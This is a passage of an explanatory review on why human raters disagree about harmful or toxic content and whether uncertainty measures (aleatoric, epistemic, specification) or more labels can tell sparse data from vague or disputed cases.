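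Nitesh Goyal and colleagues compared pools of raters on Civil Comments in 2022. Dutta and colleagues report that African American raters and LGBTQ raters in that study scored the comments as more toxic than a control pool from neither group did. Zhang and colleagues add that the effect of identity was statistically significant for comments about identity. Also in 2022, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that people closer to a social group see harms aimed at that group as more severe.

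*DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) found the same pattern within one community. Four people with experience of disability judged 525 chatbot replies, with two of them judging each reply, and the pairs disagreed on 143 replies, or 27%. Agreement was highest on categories such as physical harm, which includes telling a blind person to touch a hot pan, and was barely above chance on pity. Each rater gave the highest scores to the kinds of harm closest to her own disability. The four also rated how harmful the users' requests were on a scale from 1 to 5. Their median scores ranged from 2 to 4, but they ranked the categories of harm in almost exactly the same order, so their disagreement about the requests was mostly over how severe the harms were.

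Most toxicity datasets have only about five raters per comment, too few to compare groups on any one comment. DICES is the main exception. *DICES Dataset* (2023) describes over 2.5 million safety ratings of 1,340 chatbot conversations, in a set of 350 with 123 raters per conversation and a set of 990 with about 73. The raters came from two countries or regions, five ethnic groups and three age groups. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, cite DICES as evidence that raters' demographics predict a substantial part of their disagreement about safety.

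Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, measured how much of the division between raters is explained by their group membership, using DICES and two datasets with five or six raters per comment. To separate opposing camps from ordinary spread, they used the "normalised distance from unimodality". To calculate it, they find the highest bar in a chart of the ratings, move outwards from it to find the largest rise from one bar to the next, and divide that rise by the height of the highest bar.

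| Comment | 1 (harmless) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (very harmful) | Polarization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild insult | 2 | 5 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Satire | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 9 | (9 − 1) / 9 ≈ 0.89 |

The measure separates these two comments, though raters answering a yes-or-no question might split ten to ten on both. But it can't always separate borderline cases from disputes. If half the raters are habitually strict and half are lenient, a borderline remark can also produce two peaks.

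Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos first asked whether any grouping of raters could explain the polarization. For each comment, they looked for the least polarized group of at least three raters. In the datasets with few raters, even that group was often polarized, so no division of those raters could account for the split. In DICES, there was always a group with zero polarization. They suggest that the smaller datasets may lack raters from the group that matters. But the DICES result has a simpler explanation, because any three raters who gave the same answer form a group with zero polarization, and at least three of 70 or more raters choosing from a few answers will always agree.

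Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos then compared the polarization within real groups, such as women or Asian raters, with that within random groups of the same sizes. Ethnicity was a significant factor in three of the four datasets they analysed, counting the two parts of DICES separately, and gender was significant in most of them. The scores can range from −1 to 1, but in DICES all were within about 0.13 of zero, which suggests that ethnicity, gender and age explained little of the division there. In one of the smaller datasets, the scores were 0.21 for African American raters and 0.53 for transgender raters, but the second comes from a sample of only 31. The signs of the scores are hard to interpret because Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos explain a positive score as a group's disagreement with everyone else, while their formula gives a positive score when the group is more divided internally than a random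 group.

They also warn against pooling comments to make up for having few raters. If believers find one joke harmful and outsiders find another harmful, pooling the jokes makes the two groups' ratings look the same and hides their disagreement.

To see how many raters are enough, they drew random samples of three or more raters and checked how much the polarization estimate varied between draws. The estimates became steadier as the samples grew, but the gains were slight after about 20 raters, and some variation remained at every sample size. Only DICES has enough raters to show this, and most of its conversations are not polarized. Comments about religion or politics might need more raters.

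Group membership may also stand in for something more specific. Jaggi, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree*, built models that predict how an individual rater will label a text. When they replaced the raters' real demographics with guesses based on the raters' survey answers, the predictions were about as good. This suggests demographics add little to what the survey answers already show. For the satire, knowing whether a rater thinks mocking temples is wrong would probably help more in predicting her label than knowing her religion.

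### Disagreements that turn out to be compatible

Statistics about groups don't show what raters had in mind. *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, June 2026) examines disagreements one at a time. It uses Reddit comments in six languages, and three people per language read each comment within its thread. They judged whether the comment was potentially toxic, wrote down its main toxic implication, and answered detailed questions about it, such as whom it concerned, whether it was negative, and whether it was about the past or the future.

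For the English comments, the raters then reviewed and sorted their disagreements. They had chosen identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question, with the lowest figure for the question about time. After they corrected errors and counted compatible answers as agreement, the figure was at least 72% for every question. In one case of compatible answers, the writer of a comment about an earthquake in Turkey wondered whether God was punishing the Turks for their government. One rater recorded an implication about harm to Muslim Turks, and another recorded one about President Erdoğan's bad behaviour. Neither rater was wrong, because the comment has both implications.

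Most of the remaining disagreement was subjective, meaning that the raters read the comment differently but accepted each other's readings as valid. On at most 9% of comments for any question, they could not trace the difference to any of the other causes, usually because one rater fundamentally rejected another's interpretation.

Schouten and colleagues analysed only 47 of the 499 English comments, choosing comments on which all three raters agreed about the first four questions, including whether the comment might be toxic. The analysis therefore leaves out the disagreement that matters most to a platform, which is about whether a comment is toxic at all. Across the whole English set, agreement on that question was only fair, with a chance-corrected score of 0.35. The 47 comments show that people who agree that something is toxic can describe the toxicity in different ways without contradicting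 each other. It is not known how much of the disagreement about toxicity itself can be explained the same way.

The raters also judged their own disagreements, and people may be generous about a colleague's reading once they have seen it. Still, a rater who calls the other label defensible gives information that the label alone doesn't contain.

### Expert raters who disagree systematically

If disagreement came mostly from ignorance or carelessness, experts should agree more. Jafari and colleagues tested this in a study released in January 2026. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health, using eight scales from 1 to 5 that covered potential harm, empathy, and whether the reply was clear about the chatbot's limits. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes discussing the scales and practising together.

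The raters agreed poorly on every scale. Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and researchers usually regard anything below 0.40 as poor. Disagreement was greatest on replies about hallucinations and suicide, and least on replies about attention deficit disorder.

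The differences were also consistent. On the scale for limits, one psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. Another gave 170 replies a 4, and the first gave 163 of those a 2. In interviews afterwards, the stricter psychiatrist said a reply earned a high score only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the reply recommended professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. If the platform averages a 2 and a 4, it gets a 3, a score neither psychiatrist would have given.

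Jafari and colleagues conclude that such differences reflect competing values and that better measurement wouldn't remove them. That seems right for some of them, but the disagreement about limits may have a simpler cause. The scale didn't specify whether an explicit reminder was necessary, and clarifying this might have made the scores nearly identical. The two psychiatrists could still have disagreed about whether chatbots ought to give the reminder. With only three raters, the study also can't show whether the differences reflect schools of psychiatry or individual views.

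### Agreement in a narrow pool

Raters may agree only because they are alike. If one person in ten belongs to the religion that the satire mocks, and a platform picks five raters at random, the chance that none of them belongs to it is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The satire would then probably get five labels of "harmless" and look like a clear case in the dataset. With twenty raters, the chance falls to about 12%. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos give a related example, coded insults that only the targeted minority recognises. Most raters would call such a comment harmless because they don't know what it means, not because they hold a different opinion.

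Shared habits have the same effect, as when hurried raters all look for swearwords. Outsiders often can't check for either problem because, as Xu and colleagues report, developers of major models have published almost nothing since 2022 about who their raters are or how they trained them.

When careful raters disagree, their labels don't show whether the case is vague or disputed. Two raters might rank remarks in the same order from mildest to worst, but one might draw the line for "harmful" earlier than the other. If each thinks her line is one of several reasonable ones, the remarks between the two lines are borderline, but if each thinks the other is mistaken, they have a dispute. The labels are the same either way, even if both raters repeat the task a month later. To tell the difference, the platform would have to ask each rater whether the other's label is also acceptable.

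## Telling thin data from a vague concept by measurement

A platform can ask raters whether they accept each other's labels, but only for comments they have read. For a new comment, it has only its models' predictions. Those would be enough if they showed why the models are uncertain, because the platform could then collect more examples like the polite threat and write a policy that covers the mild insult. Machine-learning researchers have a standard formula for identifying the source of a model's uncertainty.

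### Splitting uncertainty into two parts

Each model in an ensemble gives a comment a probability of being harmful, and the average of these probabilities is the ensemble's prediction. The entropy of that average is the total uncertainty. For M models with predictions p₁ to p_M and average p̄, it divides into two parts:

H(p̄) = [H(p₁) + … + H(p_M)] / M + I.

The term with the brackets is the average entropy of the models' own predictions. It is high when each model gives the labels similar probabilities, and it counts as aleatoric uncertainty. The remainder, I, is the mutual information and counts as epistemic uncertainty. It is the average number of bits someone would learn about the predicted label by finding out which model made the prediction. If all the models give the same probability, it is zero. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) credits Depeweg and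 colleagues with formalising the split in 2018. Developers use mutual information to choose which examples to label next and to detect inputs unlike the training data.

Suppose one model has learned the abuse rule and gives the polite threat a 0.95 chance of being harmful, while another has learned the swearing rule and gives it 0.05. The average is 0.5, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each model's own prediction is fairly confident, with an entropy of only 0.29 bits, which leaves 0.71 bits of epistemic uncertainty. The formula correctly attributes most of the uncertainty to gaps in what the models have learned.

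For the mild insult, suppose the platform trained both models on the shares of raters who chose each label. Raters split evenly on such remarks, so both models give 0.5. The total is again 1 bit, but now all of it is aleatoric. That also seems right, because more labels from the raters would not improve the models' predictions for the remark.

Most platforms don't train on shares, however. Suppose instead that each comment has one hard label, "harmful" or "not harmful", and that each model has memorised the label of a different remark similar to the mild insult. One model gives the insult 0.9 and the other 0.1. The total uncertainty is still 1 bit, but 0.47 is aleatoric and 0.53 epistemic, so the insult now looks like a case of thin data.

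| Comment | Training | Two models' predictions | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite threat | Two rules fit the labels | 0.95 and 0.05 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Polite threat | Both models stay cautious about unfamiliar comments | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mild insult | Rater shares | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mild insult | One hard label each | 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

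The formula can also go wrong in the other direction. Two cautious models trained without any polite threats might both give one 0.5. Their predictions would then be identical to those of the share-trained models for the insult, so no calculation from the predictions could tell the two comments apart. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues, 2026) cites a general proof by Tomov and colleagues that different combinations of ignorance and ambiguity can lead to the same best prediction, and that no function of that prediction alone can recover which combination produced it.

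### Why the two scores move together

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, questioned both measures and the idea that the two kinds of uncertainty should add up to a total. One objection, which *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) repeats, is that mutual information isn't highest under complete ignorance.

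For example, eleven models might give a comment the probabilities 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Together, these predictions leave the whole range of probabilities open, yet their mutual information is only 0.36 bits, about half of what the two models with opposite rules produced for the polite threat. Mutual information is highest when half of the models give a probability of 0 and the other half give a probability of 1.

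*An Isotropic Approach* therefore splits the variance of the predictions instead of their entropy, which avoids this objection but doesn't help with the memorised labels. For predictions of 0.9 and 0.1, 64% of the uncertainty is epistemic under the variance split, compared with 53% under the entropy split.

*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) also shows mathematically that some pairs of aleatoric and epistemic scores can't occur when an ensemble has a limited number of models. If ten models are all completely certain and one disagrees with the rest, the epistemic score is 0.47 bits, the lowest possible score above zero for ten certain models. A milder disagreement requires a model that is less than certain, which also raises the aleatoric score. For example, if nine models give a comment 0 and the tenth gives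 it 0.1, the total is 0.081 bits, of which 0.047 is aleatoric and 0.034 epistemic. The formula assigns more than half of the uncertainty to the comment, even though the uncertainty arose only because one model differed from the rest.

Christensen and colleagues prove that when models are this confident, the aleatoric score must exceed the epistemic one. Larger networks tend to be more confident. In the paper's experiments with image classifiers of 4 to 41 million parameters, the epistemic share of total uncertainty fell as the networks grew, to about 20% for the largest. A platform that switched to a bigger classifier could therefore see its "thin data" score drop even though its training comments still had the same gaps. Adding models to the ensemble partly offsets the effect.

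In practice, the aleatoric and epistemic scores rise and fall together. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested many ways of estimating them on image classification and found strong correlations. Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues found correlations of 0.75 to 0.84 for the standard methods on five text datasets, including the hate-speech collection HateXplain. A comment that scores high on one will usually score high on the other, so a platform can't easily use the scores to decide whether to collect examples or write a policy.

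### When the models agree and the raters don't

The platform can check the ensemble by paying several people to label a sample of comments, then comparing how much the raters agree with one another to how much the models do. The formula doesn't provide this check.

| | Raters agree | Raters split |
|---|---|---|
| **Models agree** | A clear case, or a shortcut that every model has learned | Silent if every model is confident; visible in the aleatoric score if every model gives about 0.5 |
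| **Models disagree** | Thin data, as with the polite threat | Hard labels that the models have memorised differently, or a kind of comment that is both rare and unclear |

The silent case is the most worrying because nothing in the ensemble's output would prompt anyone to look. Suppose 60% of raters find a kind of joke harmful, so their labels have an entropy of 0.97 bits. If the platform keeps only the majority label, it marks nearly every such joke "harmful", and all its models learn to give a 0.95 probability of harm. The total uncertainty is then 0.29 bits and the epistemic part is zero. The models would give the same numbers for a joke that 95% of raters found harmful.

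Adding raters can make this worse. With five raters per joke, the majority says "harmful" about 68% of the time, so a well-trained model should give about 0.68, which still reflects some doubt. With 101 raters, the majority says "harmful" about 98% of the time. The raters are just as divided, but their majority verdicts give a model trained only on them almost no evidence of it.

Experiments on real posts show this kind of false confidence, though in single models and not in ensembles. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) used HateXplain, in which three raters labeled each of 20,148 posts hateful, offensive or normal. They trained the same language model in three ways and looked at the posts where raters split between "hateful" and "offensive". The figures below are the models' average confidence on the ones they got wrong.

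| Training | Confidence when wrong | Accuracy on these posts |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 0.71 | 60% |
| Shares of raters | 0.65 | 61% |
| A separate output for each rater, averaged at the end | 0.50 | 55% |

Guessing among three labels would give a confidence of 0.33. Training on individual raters made the model less confident but no more accurate. Accuracy here means agreement with the majority of three raters, so a model that gives the third rater's label on a post that split two to one is marked wrong. The accuracy figures are therefore weak evidence of which model judged the posts better, and the confidence figures are more useful.

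Yadav used Civil Comments to test a commercial model that returns a probability for each yes-or-no question. The model's uncertainty had effectively no correlation (−0.04) with the entropy of the raters' labels. For example, the model gave a 0.96 probability of toxicity to "Thank you for clearly demonstrating your lack of a functioning brain", which 59% of raters had called toxic.

Yadav partly repaired this by asking the model six narrower questions about each comment, such as whether it was obscene, threatening or insulting, and averaging the entropies of the answers. That average correlated at 0.60 with the raters' disagreement. Other questions, about sarcasm, coded language and personal targets, did hardly better than guessing. The six questions also failed on a hate-speech dataset from another platform, where they scored 0.52 at picking out the disputed comments, compared with 0.5 for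 guessing.

Classifiers built for toxicity worked without such help. On 435 comments that every system had scored, the Perspective API's uncertainty detected the disputed ones with a score of 0.75, and one version of the open-source classifier Detoxify reached 0.77. But both were trained on Civil Comments, so their training data may have included the raters' judgments of these same comments.

A platform may also have no financial reason to look for disputed comments. Yadav considers a platform for which missing a toxic comment costs 5 units, removing a harmless one costs 1 and a human review costs 0.5. If half of the raters call a comment toxic, removing it has an expected cost of 0.5, the same as a review, so reviewing it saves nothing. Choosing comments for review by the six-question measure worked about as well as choosing them at random. A platform that tunes its review queue to minimise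 these costs will tend to remove the satire automatically and never learn that its raters were divided.

### Tests against human disagreement

If the aleatoric score measures ambiguity, it should be high where people disagree, and the epistemic score should be high on unfamiliar inputs instead. Inoshita and Ueno (June 2026) tested both predictions on photographs of faces in *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*. Ten people had voted on the emotion in each photograph. They trained five copies of an image model on the majority votes and applied the standard split to 3,563 new faces.

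The aleatoric score correlated with the raters' disagreement at 0.66, and the epistemic score at 0.59. The difference is statistically reliable but small, given that the epistemic score isn't supposed to track their disagreement at all. A single model trained to predict the distribution of votes did about as well as the aleatoric score, at 0.67.

They then blurred, pixelated and otherwise damaged the photographs to make them unlike the training data, and both scores rose. The epistemic score averaged 0.60 at detecting damaged images, and the aleatoric score averaged 0.59. The epistemic score did much better, at 0.75, on 176 pictures that didn't show a face.

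Inoshita and Ueno argue that the split is valuable because it lets a system reject damaged images while keeping ambiguous faces, which it can report as ambiguous. When they set the epistemic threshold to reject 70% of the damaged images, it kept 18% of the ambiguous faces, compared with 10% when they used a single model's confidence. But rejecting 70% of all images at random would have kept about 30% of the ambiguous faces, so the epistemic score must have been higher, on the whole, for ambiguous faces than for damaged ones. Since the five models had learned from majority votes, this may be the same problem as with the mild insult, where models that memorise hard labels disagree over cases that people find unclear.

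*Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, tried the split on emotions in text. Across 23 emotions, the aleatoric score correlated with raters' disagreement at 0.49 to 0.56 on the data used for tuning and 0.34 to 0.42 on the test data. The researchers also used the epistemic score to choose which texts to label next, which is one of its main uses. Learning collapsed, while choosing texts at random or by total entropy gave stable results. One possible cause of the collapse is that the score favoured ambiguous texts, whose labels teach a model little.

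*Neural Networks with Differentiable Belief-Function Layers* (Sulc, October 2026) uses belief functions instead of ordinary probabilities. An ordinary classifier has to divide all its probability among the labels, so it gives 0.5 both when it has no evidence about a comment and when the evidence is evenly balanced. A belief function can leave part of the total uncommitted, as "don't know". Sulc's network has three output layers that each produce a belief function, and it combines them with a rule that the mathematician Ronald Yager proposed in 1987.

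Suppose one layer gives 0.8 to "harmful", another gives 0.8 to "harmless", and each leaves 0.2 uncommitted. The rule multiplies the layers' amounts together.

- "Harmful" gets 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, from the first layer's verdict and the second layer's uncommitted part.
- "Harmless" gets 0.16 in the same way.
- "Don't know" gets 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 because neither layer committed itself, plus 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 because the layers contradicted each other.

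The total for "don't know" is 0.68. In principle, its two components separately measure missing evidence (0.04) and conflicting evidence (0.64).

Sulc trained the network on hard labels and compared its "don't know" score with the votes of many raters per item. The score's correlation with human disagreement was 0.28 on 10,000 photographs and 0.35 on 1,514 pairs of sentences. Sulc counts this in the method's favour, because the network is less certain about items on which people disagree. But a score meant to measure lack of evidence then also rises for items that people find unclear even when they have all the evidence. The likely cause is the conflict component, since ambiguous items make the three layers disagree. On the sentence pairs, the entropy of an ordinary classifier correlated slightly better with human disagreement, at 0.39. All these correlations come from a single training run.

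### Training on the disagreement itself

The ensemble for faces and Sulc's network were trained on one label per item, without data on how the raters had divided. The model in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, April 2026) was trained on that information. It first predicts intermediate concepts, such as whether a restaurant review praises the service, and then predicts the final label from them. Five output layers each predict every concept, and the range of their answers, say 0.6 to 0.8, is the model's "credal" prediction, an interval of probabilities instead of a single one. The epistemic score is the variance among the five. The aleatoric score comes from a separate output trained to predict the raters' disagreement directly.

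On restaurant reviews, this aleatoric score correlated at 0.79 with the raters' responses. Without the separate output, the correlation fell to 0.36, and two substitutes that needed no information about disagreement reached 0.41 and 0.52. The epistemic score barely changed in any of these versions, so most of the gain came from the raters' labels rather than from better use of the ensemble.

The 0.79 figure overstates how well the system predicts disagreement, though. It measures how often raters answered "unknown" to a question about a review, which they did for about half of the labels. If a review never mentions noise, every rater should answer "unknown" to the question about noise, and so agree perfectly. The correlation was highest, at 0.83, for noise, the topic with the most "unknown" answers. On HateXplain, where raters did choose different labels, the correlation was between 0.41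 and 0.46 for the smaller language models, compared with 0.27 for the best rival method.

Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues suggest a different action for each combination of scores.

| Epistemic | Aleatoric | Suggested action | Accuracy on restaurant reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Decide automatically | 79% |
| High | Low | Collect more training data | 57% |
| Low | High | Ask a person | 86% |
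| High | High | Decline to answer | 65% |

One review in the "collect more data" group praised the lobster macaroni and called the service terrible. Any reader would understand it, but the model misclassified it. The "ask a person" group included the one-word review "Disappointing.", which the model classified correctly, although readers might disagree about what had disappointed the customer. The model was most accurate in that group, so a platform that sent people only the comments it expected the model to misclassify would skip comments like this one. That is one reason to keep the two scores separate.

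Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues developed the idea further by training the epistemic output on the model's own mistakes and the aleatoric output on the entropy of the raters' labels. Training either output did not change any parameters they shared. The correlation between the two scores fell from about 0.8 to between 0.05 and 0.08. Part of that drop came from a training penalty on correlation. Without the penalty, the correlation on restaurant reviews was between 0.12 and 0.23, still far below that of the standard methods. On HateXplain, the aleatoric output had a correlation of 0.68 with the entropy of the raters' labels, compared with 0.34 for an ordinary ensemble.

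Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues point out that low correlation alone doesn't show that each score measures what its name suggests. They also tested the scores on questions whose ambiguity they could estimate from a large collection of text, without raters. The aleatoric output followed that ambiguity less closely, with correlations of 0.42 and 0.45. Performance at detecting wrong answers fell from 0.73 on the least ambiguous questions to 0.53 on the most ambiguous for an ordinary ensemble's epistemic score, and from 0.76 to 0.65 for theirs.

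A platform can predict fairly well which comments will divide its raters if it keeps each rater's labels, which most platforms throw away. But an output trained to predict disagreement gives the mild insult and the satire the same high score, because raters split evenly on both.

### A third term for missing information

In *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (November 2026), Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues divided aleatoric uncertainty into two parts. In their example, a model asked "Who won the race?" may be uncertain because it doesn't know which race the user means. More training wouldn't help, so this uncertainty isn't epistemic, but the user could remove it with a few words. The paper calls this part specification uncertainty, and calls what would remain after the user's reply residual aleatoric uncertainty.

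To estimate the parts, they ask another language model for several possible clarifications of the input, then have every model in the ensemble answer each clarified version.

1. The residual part is the average entropy of the answers to the clarified versions.
2. For each model, they average its answers over the clarifications and take the entropy of that average. The mean of these entropies, minus the residual part, is the specification part. It is the number of bits that a clarification would remove on average.
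3. The epistemic part is whatever remains of the total, as in the standard split.

Hou and colleagues published an earlier method in 2024 that also generated clarifications, but it used a single model and classed all the uncertainty left after clarification as epistemic. Vashurin and colleagues object that even a perfect model would have some uncertainty left if the answer is a matter of chance. Treating that uncertainty as ignorance would lead developers to try to improve a model that can't get any better.

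They tested the specification score on two sets of questions. In one, they deleted the key detail from 1,000 passages and checked whether each score could tell the damaged passages from the originals. The other contained 1,141 ambiguous questions and 830 unambiguous ones. The results below are for an ensemble of four different models, and guessing would give 0.5.

| Measure | Passages with a missing detail | Ambiguous questions |
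|---|---|---|
| Specification | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Standard total | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Standard aleatoric | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Standard epistemic | 0.71 | 0.45 |

The standard total nearly ties with the new specification score on the damaged passages. A passage without its key detail probably leaves the models with no good answer, and any measure of uncertainty will detect that. On the ambiguous questions, the standard measures were no better than guessing, while the specification score had some success. In two other ensembles, each made from versions of one model, the specification score reached 0.78 and 0.77 on damaged passages, against 0.73 and 0.76 for the standard total. On ambiguous questions it reached 0.66 and 0.67, against 0.50 and 0.49. The advantage on ambiguous questions is therefore consistent, but even 0.67 is modest. The standard total was usually better than any of the three new parts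 at detecting wrong answers to the undamaged and unambiguous questions.

Vashurin and colleagues' split suggests a way to separate the satire from the mild insult, though they didn't study harm. Here, the missing information is which group of raters is judging. Suppose half the raters are believers and half are outsiders, and both models have learned that believers call the headline harmful with probability 0.9 and outsiders with probability 0.1. If the group is unknown, each model gives 0.5, and the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Knowing the group removes 0.53 bits and leaves 0.47. For the mild insult, the two groups give the same answer, so knowing the group removes nothing.

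| Comment | Model A, believers and outsiders | Model B, believers and outsiders | Residual | Specification | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite threat | 0.95 and 0.95 | 0.05 and 0.05 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Mild insult | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Satire | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0 |

Each comment now has its largest score in a different column. The satire scores 0.53 bits, the same as the mild insult did with memorised labels, because both scores are calculated from predictions of 0.9 and 0.1. The insult's predictions came from two models that had memorised different labels, while the satire's come from two groups of people.

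The method works only if the platform knows something about its raters. Vashurin and colleagues say that inputs and labels alone can't determine how the aleatoric part divides. They used a language model to supply the missing information by generating guesses about what users might have meant, and they warn that too narrow a range of guesses will make the estimate of the specification part too small. A language model used to guess how believers would react to a headline could also produce too narrow a range, so recording who the raters are would be safer.

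The result also depends on which groups the platform chooses. If it records its raters' ages but not their religion, and the young and the old are equally divided over the satirical headline, the specification part is zero and the headline looks just like the mild insult. Very small groups cause the opposite error. If every rater is a group of one and labels each comment once, knowing the rater always reveals the label, so even the mild insult seems to have no residual uncertainty. To avoid this, the platform would need several raters in each group, or several labels of the same comment from each rater.

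The size of the groups affects the result too. If only one rater in ten is a believer, the average prediction for the headline is 0.18 and the total uncertainty is 0.68 bits. Knowing the rater's group removes only 0.21 of those bits. The believers object just as strongly as before, but the score falls by more than half because there are fewer of them. A platform that ranked comments by this score would put disputes involving small minorities near the bottom.

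## Whether more labels can settle a vague or disputed case

A platform whose models disagree about whether a comment is harmful will often buy more labels. It can have more people rate that comment, have people rate similar comments, or collect comments from a source it has not sampled before, such as another forum.

| Purchase | Polite threat | Mild insult | Satire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 more raters for the same comment | All of them say "harmful" | About half say "harmful" | The believers among them say "harmful" |
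| 1,000 more comments of the same kind | The models learn that polite threats are harmful | The models learn to give such remarks about 0.5 | The models learn what share of the raters are believers |
| 1,000 comments from another forum | They may include the platform's first polite threats | The labels show where another group of people draws the line | Believers may now be the majority |

All three purchases can settle the polite threat. For the other two comments, they give the platform more exact information about its raters.

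### A hundred raters for one comment

Suppose that exactly half of the people who might rate the mild insult would call it harmful. In a random sample of n raters, the share who say "harmful" will differ from one half by chance. The typical size of that difference is the standard error,

√(0.5 × 0.5 / n).

| Raters | Standard error of the share | Average entropy of their labels |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.83 bits |
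| 20 | 0.11 | 0.96 bits |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.99 bits |

The population is evenly divided over the mild insult, so the entropy of its labels is 1 bit, however many raters the platform hires. Small samples tend to hide some of this division, so adding raters tends to make the insult look more divided. Among five raters, for example, at least four will agree three times in eight, which makes the comment look fairly clear.

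Extra raters are useful when the first few gave a misleading result. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, tested this with ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 new labels for each of 4,645 natural language inference items, the same task as in VariErr. Two of its three parts contain only items on which the original five raters had split three to two. The majority label changed on 25% of the items in one of those parts and 32% in the other.

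One item described a woman on a bench wearing headphones. Three of the first five raters thought it followed that she was listening to music, but 93 of the next 100 thought it didn't. Another described a person gliding with a huge parachute at sunrise. Three of the first five raters thought it followed that the person was falling to safety, and the next 100 split 50 to 50. The two items looked equally disputed after five labels each, but the next 100 showed that raters mostly agree about the headphones and are evenly split over the parachute.

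Nie and colleagues then gave 200 items from each part to a second group of 100 new raters. The two groups' label distributions were close, but their majority labels differed on 6% of the items in one of the parts with three-to-two splits and on 14% in the other. The majority label of a nearly even item is unstable even with 100 raters. If 52% of a population would call a comment harmful, a sample of 101 raters has only about a 66% chance of producing the same majority, and raising that chance to 95% takes roughly 1,700 raters. Even then, the platform would have learned only what most of that population says about the comment.

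### Where extra raters stop helping

In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) measured how much models gain from extra raters. He trained a language model on the share of raters who chose each label for 2,179 ChaosNLI items, calculated from 3, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 raters per item. He then compared the model's predictions on new items with the shares among all 100 raters. One score measured how closely the predictions matched those shares, and the other measured whether the model was most uncertain about the items that divided people most.

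The main data don't concern harm, but Kohli repeated the experiment on the 990 chatbot conversations in DICES, which people had rated as safe or unsafe. The table shows the gain over training on majority labels for each number of raters, as a share of the gain from training on every available rater.

| Raters per item | ChaosNLI: matching the shares | ChaosNLI: finding the divisive items | DICES: matching the shares | DICES: finding the divisive items |
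|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% | 90% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% | 96% | 83% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% | 97% | 90% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% | 98% | 93% |

A few raters are enough to estimate the share of the most popular label, which largely determines how well the predictions match. Entropy also depends on the shares of the less popular labels, which take more raters to estimate. Kohli treats the DICES result as exploratory because that experiment differed from the main one in six ways, including the number of labels and the model's earlier training. On both datasets, the gain is that the model reproduces the raters' uncertainty better. When the curve levels off, the model has learned nearly all it can from the raters about how they would label the items, and it is still uncertain about the items they disagree on.

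With a fixed budget, more raters per comment means fewer comments, and studies of this trade-off have had conflicting results. In *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), which used three collections of labelled emotions, spreading the budget over more items did better than concentrating it in all 15 comparisons. On one collection, the first extra label for an item improved predictions of the other raters' labels more than twice as much as the second did. In *More Labels or Cases?* (2024), Gruber, Hechinger and colleagues tried to estimate how raters confuse one label with another, and found that a few items with many labels each worked reasonably well while many items with few labels each failed.

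The two results are compatible because they concern different goals. A platform should spread its labels across many comments if it wants to predict how people will rate most of them, but it needs many labels on a particular comment to know whether that comment divides people. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) recommends more raters per item for comparing two models reliably than earlier calculations did, because each rater's habits affect many items. Accounting for those habits raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 on DICES and from 9 to 20 on a toxicity dataset.

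### The argument against settling cases by labels

The argument that more labels can't settle the mild insult has four steps.

1. A label records how one rater applied the word "harmful" to one comment.
2. When a comment is an absolute borderline case, raters who understand the word and know all the relevant facts hesitate or divide.
3. More labels from such raters therefore record more hesitation and division.
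4. So more labels can measure the division more exactly, but they can't show that the comment is harmful or that it is harmless.

One objection to the first step is that a label sometimes records more than the use of a word. When raters from the group a remark targets call it harmful, they may be reporting that it hurt them, and how much it hurt is a fact about the world. That is a good reason to ask raters directly whether a remark hurt them, but for the mild insult, their answers would not settle whether so small a hurt counts as harm.

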